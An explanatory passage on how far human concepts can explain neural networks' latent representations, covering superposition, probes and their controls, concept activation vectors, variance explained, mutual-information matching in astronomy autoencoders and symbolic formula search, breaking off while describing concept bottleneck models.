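# How far human concepts can explain learned latent representations

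## Latent representations and what it means to explain one

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. A series of layers then each compute a new list from the previous one, and the network produces its output from the last list. The lists between the input and the output are the network's latent representations of the input. A layer's latent space is the space of all the lists it can produce, and the numbers in a list, singly or together, are called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, try to describe in human terms what the activations represent. This is easy for some activations, but for many others nobody has found a description that fits.

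Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey models built on language in *The Latent Space*. They note that such a model's text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which anyone can read, while the individual dimensions of its latent space have no straightforward correspondence to anything people would recognise.

### A small example

A toy example shows why. dSprites is a standard test set of 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white images, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart at some size, rotation and position. Its 737,280 images cover every combination. Suppose that an encoder network compresses the 4,096 pixel values of each image into six latent numbers, and a decoder network redraws the image from them. Training repeatedly runs an image through both networks, measures how far the redrawn pixels are from the originals, and adjusts the networks' weights slightly to reduce the difference.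 Because the decoder receives only the six numbers, they come to carry the shape, size, rotation and position.

These representations carry some concepts better than others. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, trained autoencoders of roughly this kind and studied "loud" concepts, those that change the input a lot. A loud concept has a larger effect on the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder learns it first. When the researchers made horizontal and vertical position much louder than the other properties, they could recover the quieter ones much less accurately.

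The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether people can interpret the latent numbers. Suppose that, by chance, the first latent number is horizontal position and the second is vertical position. If we replace them with their sum and difference, and change the decoder's first layer to undo the replacement, every redrawn image and the error stay the same, but neither number means "horizontal position" any more. Training to reduce the error therefore doesn't favor the readable version over the mixed one. Kazhdan and colleagues cite a similar 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that, without supervision, autoencoders of this family can arrive at infinitely many different sets of latent factors, with no guarantee that people can interpret the set they reach. The same problem applies to language models. Their usual objective, as Yu and colleagues describe it, concerns the probability of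 the next token and doesn't specify how the layers in between are organized.

### Features, concepts and units

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered limiting features to properties that humans understand, but were unhappy with that definition. If AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed, that structure should count as a feature. A concept is a property that people can recognise, name and apply to new cases. A descriptor is anything human-readable that someone offers as an explanation, such as a label, a measured quantity, an equation or a sentence. How far a model's features coincide with human concepts is an empirical question.

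An explanation also has to be about a particular part of the latent space, and there are several candidates. The most obvious is the neuron, a single unit of a layer, with one activation per input (or per token, in a language model). Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors that Elhage and colleagues point to in an early image classifier. Others are harder to interpret because they are what researchers call polysemantic. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to unrelated kinds of text, including academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

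Training can favour mixtures of this sort. Bricken and colleagues calculate the loss for a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

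A direction is a weighted combination of latent dimensions, treated as one axis. In the scrambled encoder above, horizontal position still lies along the direction "first number plus second number". Some properties need a group of dimensions. Rotation, for example, fits badly on a line because 359° and 1° are almost the same orientation but fall at opposite ends. Two numbers that trace a circle can represent rotation without this break.

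The remaining candidate is an item in a learned dictionary. Here a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns a large stock of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues write this as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of item i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that item on this input, zero for nearly all items. The dictionary can be much larger than the layer. Theirs ran from 512 to 131,072 items, for a layer of 512 neurons.

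### Features as directions, and more features than dimensions

The dictionary equation rests on an assumption about how networks store information, the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate it with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline's representation would be the sum of directions for tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, England, a decisive victory and so on. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Working out from the raw text that the victory was decisive can take an arbitrarily complicated computation.

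The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers more than one claim. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that use it, 447 of them from 2025, and distinguished a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Several language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which contradicts the strong version. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend that researchers state the model, layer, feature and dataset each time they invoke the hypothesis. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that, in image models, a flat boundary may separate two groups of images well even when no single direction consistently turns members of one group into members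 of the other.

If features are directions, a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are present at once. For example, three features can be arrows from the centre of a clock face, with A pointing to 12, B to 4 and C to 8. The face has two dimensions, so every activation is a pair of numbers, horizontal and vertical. We can read a feature back by measuring how far the activation extends along its arrow and setting negative results to zero, as the common activation function ReLU does.

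| Features present | The two latent numbers | Reading along A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.87, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered perfectly. If two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out and look the same as no features. Neither latent number represents a single feature. For example, the vertical one goes up with A and down with B or C.

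Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves. They trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition is the hypothesis that full-sized networks do the same, storing more features than they have neurons by overlapping their directions. This is geometrically possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the capacity remains exponential in the number of neurons even if the next layer has to read each feature out linearly. But Elhage and colleagues'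 2022 demonstration used tiny networks and synthetic data, and they thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Readable, used, exhausted

Suppose that a probe, a small model trained to predict a labelled property from activations, recovers "heart" from the six latent numbers with high accuracy. This result supports the claim that the concept can be read from the representation, but not that the model uses the concept or that the concept captures everything that part of the representation carries. Saying that the encoder "has the concept of a heart" treats these three claims as one.

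To show that a model uses the information in a representation, someone has to change the representation and see whether the output changes in the expected way. In practice, this test and probing can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the image patches that contain the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something similar for a model that solves Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables, but removing the directions they had found did about as much damage as removing random ones.

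Probes still have some value. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also concludes that many of the features a probe relies on are mere readouts, but it did find a subset that influenced both the probe and the model's behaviour. The reasonable standard is probably the one that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) adopt from neuroscience in *Representation biases*. Under this standard, a pattern of activity represents something if one can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour accordingly.

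A concept can pass both tests and still describe only part of what its unit represents. The polysemantic neuron in the small language model responds to Korean text, and the model may well use it to predict Korean, but the neuron also responds to citations and HTTP requests. The problem also arises in networks designed around concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues discuss models that must make every prediction from scores for a list of human-labelled concepts. If the task depends on something missing from the list, either the model is less accurate or the scores pick up "impurities", information unrelated to their labels. Judging whether a description is complete requires measuring what it leaves out.

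### Fraction of variance explained

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Take an explanation, reconstruct the activation from it, and compare the error with that of the laziest possible guess, the average activation. In the form that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use,

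FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the mean activation, and E an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0. (A reconstruction worse than the mean scores below 0.) The part that fails to come back, h − ĥ, is the unexplained remainder. With one latent number and four inputs:

- Activations 2, 4, 6, 8 have mean 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20.
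- Reconstructions 3, 4, 6, 7 have squared errors 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so FVE = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

An explanation with an FVE of 0.9 can capture more or less than nine tenths of what matters to the model, because variance measures only how much a number varies, and the next layer can multiply a small variation by a large weight. For example, dividing one of the encoder's six numbers by ten and multiplying the matching decoder weights by ten leaves the images unchanged but reduces that number's variance to a hundredth of its former value.

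Lampinen and colleagues describe a case in which training itself produces such an imbalance. A small network learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function), and answered both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the answers, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. An explanation that recovered only the easy feature would therefore account for about ten times as much variance as one that recovered only the hard feature, though each would miss one of the network's two tasks. The order of learning is part of the cause, since training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the easy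 feature's share of variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it.

The same thing happens in a large language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, identified a set of directions tied to words that the model is disposed to say. It defined the J-space as the part of latent space that can be built from a few of these directions at a time. The researchers split the model's internal vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a J-space part, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Then they asked the model to think of an item and name it, and swapped in one part or the other from a different item's vector, with both parts scaled to equal size. The new item became one of the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, but in only 5% when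 they swapped the remainder. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of total activation variance, yet Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that deleting its contents reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero. The model could still speak fluently and look up facts in a passage, so the other nine tenths matter too. How much each part matters depends on the task, which FVE does not take into account.

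### Four reasons why a unit may resist explanation

When a latent unit matches none of the descriptors researchers have tried, they cannot tell why from the poor score alone. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The list of descriptors may lack the right concept, even when that concept is ordinary. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% accuracy, while probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75%. Nobody had initially listed "my stone" and "your stone", so the low accuracy for black and white looked like evidence that the network did not store the board in a simple form.

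The researchers may instead have chosen the wrong unit. In the encoder with the sum and the difference, every concept on the list is correct, but no single latent number matches any of them. Polysemantic neurons could be another example, if superposition explains them. The same problem arises when someone inspects a circle of weekdays along only one line, because two different days can land on the same point.

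A third possibility is that no short description exists. The unit may be the right one and the feature real, but describing the feature would take pages of conditions and exceptions. This case is hard to distinguish from one where the vocabulary is missing a term, because the length of a description depends on the vocabulary available. AlphaFold's hypothetical chemical structure, for example, would have a one-word description once chemists named it. Strong evidence would be a feature whose description stays long however much vocabulary people add, which is hard to establish.

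Finally, there may be nothing to describe, either because the unit is noise left over from the random starting weights or because neither the data nor the model's behaviour fixes its form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a test for the second case. If an internal quantity changes when the weights are rewritten without changing what the model computes, that quantity is a property of the particular weights chosen and not of the model. The paper's example is attention, the mechanism by which language models relate one token to another. Attention compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and in its basic form one can stretch and skew all the queries, apply the compensating change to the keys, and get identical outputs. The angle between two queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, and so does any meaning that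 someone reads into it. The dSprites encoder has the same freedom. If it is trained twice from different starting weights, the fourth latent number of one copy may have no counterpart in the other, even if both copies redraw every heart and square equally well.

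## Choosing candidate descriptors: concept lists, measured quantities and equations

A latent unit can only match a descriptor that somebody has proposed. Researchers mostly get candidates by collecting labelled examples of concepts, taking measured quantities from a catalogue, or having a program search through equations. They can also ask a language model to describe a neuron. Each method rules out some explanations in advance, however carefully the researchers test the rest.

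### Concepts defined by examples

Suppose we want to know whether an image classifier represents stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define the concept using photographs of striped things, as few as 30 in some experiments, and a set of random photographs. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in latent space perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. "Striped" doesn't have to be a label the network was trained to predict.

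Up to this point the CAV is an ordinary linear probe, so it shows only that the concept is readable. The method, called Testing with CAVs (TCAV), then checks whether the network's answers are sensitive to that direction. For the class "zebra" and an image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the image's activations at the chosen layer, h is the function that computes the zebra score from those activations, and v is the CAV, scaled to length one. If we push the activations a tiny step in the striped direction, S is the rate at which the zebra score rises. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it rises at all:

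TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, the rest of the network computes the zebra score as a² − b, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (2a, −1), so S = 1.2a − 0.8. Four zebra photographs with a = 0.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 2 give S = −0.56, 0.28, 1.0 and 1.6. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the sign of S, so the second photograph counts as much as the fourth. S also describes only the effect of a tiny step, and removing the stripes altogether might change the prediction quite differently.

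Any two sets of images produce a concept activation vector (CAV), even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In widely used classifiers, the concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

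This test filters out meaningless directions, but a meaningful direction can still have the wrong name. A CAV trained on pictures of "CEO" and used to sort images of stripes ranked three pinstripe images highest. The vector had apparently picked up the suits and ties common to the CEO pictures.

### Whether the probe has learned the property by itself

Because a probe is also a trained model, a flexible enough one can learn the property itself and use the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They predicted parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. Because the tags are random,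 a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one did almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the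 second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there.

Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of a linguistic one. A more basic problem is that accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as on the probe, although it is assumed to depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the same control task was substantially lower for a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore mixes the effects of the probe and the representation. The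 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which seems a little too strong.

A control is probably most useful when researchers design it to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two language models predict which internal states lead to success on a task. Success rates differ by position in the sequence, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomises which questions are marked as successes. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks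 a random success above a random failure. Their lead averaged 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly more, 0.284, on LLaMA 3.1 8B, so position alone doesn't explain the probes' performance. However, some questions may be easier than others, and a probe that detected the easy ones would also beat both controls.

### The same concept from different pictures

Even a sound probe's results depend on the images that define its concepts. These images usually come from a "probe dataset", which has concept labels and is typically not the network's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) changed only the probe dataset, comparing ADE20k (19,733 images) with Pascal (10,103 images). They kept the explanation method and the network, a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, fixed.

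The explanations differed greatly between the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One method explained each scene prediction as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the concept that activates it strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets. One was labelled pool table with ADE20k and horse with Pascal.

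Both labels could be partly right if such a neuron is polysemantic. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this, but found that a neuron's score for the label from the other dataset usually fell below the method's threshold for a match.

Their result for CAVs is more troubling. They trained vectors for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal, then measured the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was only about 0.08, although the vectors detected their concepts well, with mean AUROCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. The two vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.267, and those for "rock" were essentially perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different make-up of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k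 images. A linear classifier uses whatever separates its examples, which can include the things that usually appear next to a dog. It is therefore risky to treat a vector trained on one dataset as the only direction for a concept. The researchers recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but acknowledge that there are few labelled datasets to choose from.

They also asked whether the network could plausibly be using the concepts to make its decisions. If a network recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. They measured this with normalised average precision, a detection score that adjusts for how rare each thing is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a standard collection and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the concepts in its explanation scored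 less: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained end to end on scenes, while the concepts got only a linear model on top of ready-made features. Still, if a linear model can hardly find screen doors in a network's features, it is doubtful that the network identifies bathrooms by them.

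The length of the concept list matters for readers of the explanation. NetDissect uses 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, showed them images with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to tick, and asked them to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
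| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People spotted concepts more slowly and less accurately when there were more of them, and their guesses did not improve. Given standard deviations above 20 percentage points, even eight concepts were barely better than showing ten images that the network had put in the same class. When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones were more often correct, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. The participants had little background in machine learning, and engineers looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

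More recent work avoids collecting images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) take their concept vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared latent space. They average the representations of several captions that mention a concept, such as a harbour, and fit a linear map between CLIP's latent space and that of the classifier under study. They then erase concepts from the classifier's activations, a larger change than TCAV's tiny steps. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all others on the list are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some images of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction.

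One of the erasure methods makes the activation perpendicular to the vectors of the erased concepts and otherwise changes it as little as possible, so any part of the activation that lies along no listed concept remains. The test therefore shows that "harbour" is enough when that unlisted part is also present, and the unlisted part may contribute to the result.

Describing concepts in text makes it easy to lengthen a list, but someone still has to think of every entry. The results can't include a property for which nobody can supply pictures or a word, such as a pattern in chess that no player has noticed.

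### Measured quantities

In the sciences, the candidates are often existing measurements, such as the temperature of a star. The task is to match latent dimensions to these quantities. Ordinary correlation works poorly here because it detects only straight-line relationships. Sedaghat, Romaniello and colleagues (2020), in *Machines Learn to Infer Stellar Parameters*, trained an autoencoder on about 270,000 spectra, mostly of stars, and found a latent dimension that tracked radial velocity, the speed at which a star approaches or recedes. The relationship was symmetric around zero, so stars approaching and receding at the same speed had similar latent values. With equal numbers of both, the correlation would be close to zero.

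Mutual information doesn't have this problem. For a latent dimension X and a quantity Y, it is

I(X; Y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy

The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. The result, the mutual information, is how much knowing one variable tells us about the other, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. If a latent dimension determines which of four equally common shapes an image shows, the mutual information between the dimension and the shape is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If both variables follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.22 nats. Transforming either variable reversibly doesn't change the mutual information, so the cube of a latent value has the same mutual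 information with temperature as the value itself.

The difficulty is that the formula needs the full joint distribution, while researchers have only a finite sample. They can sort the data into bins and count, but the answer depends heavily on the number of bins. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, fit a smooth distribution instead. Their estimator, GMM-MI, works as follows:

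1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the scatter plot of X against Y. Start from several random positions and check each fit on data held back for the purpose.
2. Add clouds one at a time until the fit to the held-back data stops improving.
3. Draw new samples from the data with replacement, typically 100 times, and refit the mixture to each.
4. Calculate the mutual information of each fitted mixture, and report the mean and the spread.

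The spread matters because even unrelated variables look slightly related in a small sample. In a test with 200 data points and a known true value, an older nearest-neighbour estimator was off by a factor of four when combined with this kind of resampling, while the GMM-MI estimate agreed with the true value.

Piras and colleagues tried it on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 synthetic images that vary in six properties: shape, scale, orientation and the colours of the floor, wall and object. They trained an autoencoder with six latent dimensions, enough for each to match one property, and added a penalty that encourages the dimensions to be independent. Four of the dimensions each carried information about just one property, but the other two, z₂ and z₄, both carried information about scale and shape. A researcher with only scale on the list could label either one "scale" and have no way of noticing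 that it also carried information about shape. The mutual information between z₂ and z₄ was 0.04 nats, compared with less than 0.0001 for any other pair.

In real data, a dimension may match two quantities because they are correlated, either in nature or because of the telescope. One dimension in the network of Sedaghat and colleagues matched both effective temperature and surface gravity. When they plotted the two quantities against each other, they found that a star's gravity could largely be predicted from its temperature in their sample, so a separate dimension for gravity would have added little information. Mutual information alone can't show which of the two quantities the dimension represents, and for this set of stars there may be no answer.

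### When a dimension matches nothing on the list

*QUEST* (Guarneri, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) trained an autoencoder with 11 latent dimensions on 18,221 spectra of quasars, which are very bright objects powered by black holes that are swallowing matter. It used GMM-MI to compare each dimension with the properties in an existing catalogue. Most dimensions were related to several properties at once. LD5, for instance, was related to total luminosity, black hole mass and brightness in the continuum (the smooth part of the spectrum), while LD11 was related mostly to the continuum's slope. *QUEST* leaves LD3 and LD9 out of the published comparison because their correlations were minimal.

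The general reasons why a unit may resist explanation give four possibilities here.

**The model may not use the dimension.** Guarneri and colleagues found that the model's error on held-out spectra stopped improving beyond about ten dimensions, so an eleventh may have added little. Changing one dimension while holding the others fixed shows whether it affects the spectrum the model produces. They did this for all 11 and describe clear effects for LD2, LD5, LD8, LD10 and LD11. This is consistent with LD3 and LD9 having less effect, though a small effect on the spectrum can still be important.

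**It may carry noise**, such as random errors in individual measurements. QUEST offers mild evidence against this. When the researchers drew a two-dimensional map of the latent space and coloured each quasar by the quality of its measurement, they saw no pattern. Sedaghat and colleagues also argue that random noise has no pattern shared between spectra, so a network could reproduce it only by memorising every pixel of every spectrum, which is more than a handful of latent numbers can store.

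**A latent dimension that matches nothing on the list may represent a property the list omits.** Sedaghat and colleagues' model of stellar spectra had 128 latent dimensions, of which six varied enough to look informative. Two of these matched quantities on a list of six, and four matched none. The researchers then changed those four by hand and watched how the spectra responded. One seemed to be partly about the star's rotation, which broadens its spectral lines. Another tracked luminosity, but only in stars cooler than about 4,500 K. A third affected only even cooler stars, and they found no explanation for it. The last altered the overall shape of the spectrum in stars hotter than the Sun, possibly because of a surrounding disc or a companion star. Rotation and luminosity are standard ideas in astronomy, but neither was on the list. The luminosity case also shows that an average over all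 stars can hide a relationship that holds for only a few of them.

**The property may be spread over several dimensions.** Suppose a property is the sum of 11 independent latent numbers, each drawn from the same normal distribution. Together they determine it exactly, but each has a squared correlation of only 1/11 with it, and so a mutual information of about 0.05 nats, which is easy to dismiss as negligible. Comparing dimensions one at a time can also miss a relationship completely. If two latent numbers are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and the property is their product, each number alone has zero mutual information with the property, even though the pair determines it.

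The published results don't show which of these explanations applies to LD3 and LD9. The first looks most likely for at least one of them, given where the error levelled off.

Strong matches also need careful interpretation. Guarneri and colleagues think the links between LD5 and luminosity or black hole mass probably come from the way the survey selected its quasars. The stellar network shows more directly that the choice of data matters. Some stars appear in the archive thousands of times, and Sedaghat and colleagues had reduced their weight in training. When they trained again without this correction, the two dimensions specific to cool stars disappeared, while those for temperature and radial velocity remained.

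### Searching for an equation

A catalogue of candidate quantities can only confirm that a network has learned something scientists already measure. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, argue that such a catalogue is unsuited to making discoveries, and propose a method that doesn't need one. In their method, a program builds formulas from variables and basic operations and looks for one that describes a given neuron.

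The obvious approach is to look for a formula that reproduces the neuron's values. This tends to fail, because a network that has learned a simple quantity g has no reason to store it in a simple form. What the neuron computes is more likely to be

f(x) = φ(g(x))

where φ is some reversible distortion that nobody would want to read. Patel and Wetzel get rid of φ by looking at gradients. By the chain rule,

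∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

Here φ′ is a number, which changes the length of the gradient but keeps it on the same line. Scaling all gradients to length one removes the distortion, except possibly for a sign.

Functions whose gradients are parallel everywhere encode the same concept, in the sense that they group the same inputs together. On a map, for example, the gradient of the altitude points straight uphill, at right angles to the contours. If one map gives the altitude in metres and another gives its cube, their uphill directions agree everywhere, so their contours have the same shape and only the labels differ. Patel and Wetzel treat all functions with parallel gradients as one class and search it for a member that people can read.

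Take a neuron that computes (x² + y²)³. Its gradient is 6(x² + y²)² · (x, y). At the point (3, 4) that is (11,250, 15,000), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the much simpler x² + y² at the same point is (6, 8), which also scales to (0.6, 0.8). The search scores each candidate by the average squared distance between its scaled gradients and the neuron's. With just two test points, some candidates would score as follows:

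| Candidate | Scaled gradient at (3, 4) | Scaled gradient at (1, 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.60, 0.80 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| √(x² + y²) | 0.60, 0.80 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| x² + 2y² | 0.35, 0.94 | 1, 0 | 0.04 |
| x + y | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.30 |

A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects the better formulas, then alters and recombines them, favouring those that are both short and accurate. The top two candidates and the neuron's own formula all fit perfectly and all express distance from the centre, so the choice between them depends on their length and on which operations the program may use.

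Parallel gradients don't guarantee that two functions encode the same concept. For example, suppose g = x² and a neuron computes x² for positive x but 2x² for negative x. Their gradients point the same way everywhere, yet g is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, while the neuron outputs 1 and 2. The contours of g match the neuron's on each side of zero, but not across both sides. Patel and Wetzel acknowledge that their search could return a formula that is correct only within separate regions, and report that this never happened in their experiments.

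Those experiments used Siamese networks, which learn to give similar outputs for inputs that belong together. In one set, the inputs were positions and velocities of moving particles, and the network had to judge whether two snapshots showed the same particle. It can do this by computing a quantity that stays constant along the particle's path, such as its energy. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴, the search returned v² + x² + 0.513x⁴, which is almost exactly twice the energy and therefore the same concept. In another set, the inputs were matrices, and the network learned the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). When the researchers made the trace useless by giving all the matrices the same one, the network learned the determinant instead, and the search found that too. The search recovered the correct quantity in all 12 experiments.

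This is an impressive record, but the researchers already knew the correct formulas. Each search produces a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and Patel and Wetzel reported the one that most closely matched the correct expression. They note that this formula often sits where the error drops most steeply. A scientist could use that as a rule for an unknown quantity, but it would sometimes pick the wrong formula. In some cases the network itself had learned only a polynomial approximation, and they obtained the exact quantity by widening the range of the training data, which is harder to justify when the exact quantity is unknown. The experiments show that the right formula is among the candidates, but give weaker evidence that a scientist could pick it out.

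The program can't find a quantity that needs an operation it lacks, or one whose formula is too long for the search to reach. Each input must also mean something by itself. Patel and Wetzel's networks had at most 16 input numbers, such as positions, velocities and matrix entries. A formula for the concept "heart-shaped" in terms of the 4,096 pixel values of a dSprites image would be far too long to find.

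A short formula is not necessarily a concept. If a neuron adds a particle's horizontal and vertical positions, as in the scrambled encoder, the search should find x + y easily. That equation would be correct and readable, but it would not show that the neuron was the wrong unit to describe.

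## What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

Testing a trained network for concepts doesn't show how much else it represents. Designers of concept bottleneck models try to settle this in advance by fixing a list of concepts before training and requiring the model to compute every prediction from its scores for those concepts. Ideally, each score would represent only the concept it is labeled with, but in practice the scores often carry other information too.

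### Predicting through named concepts

The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept on the list. The second, f, receives only these scores and computes the prediction, f(g(x)). For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red wing" and "hooked beak", and the prediction would be the species. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independently:** g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
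- **Sequentially:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
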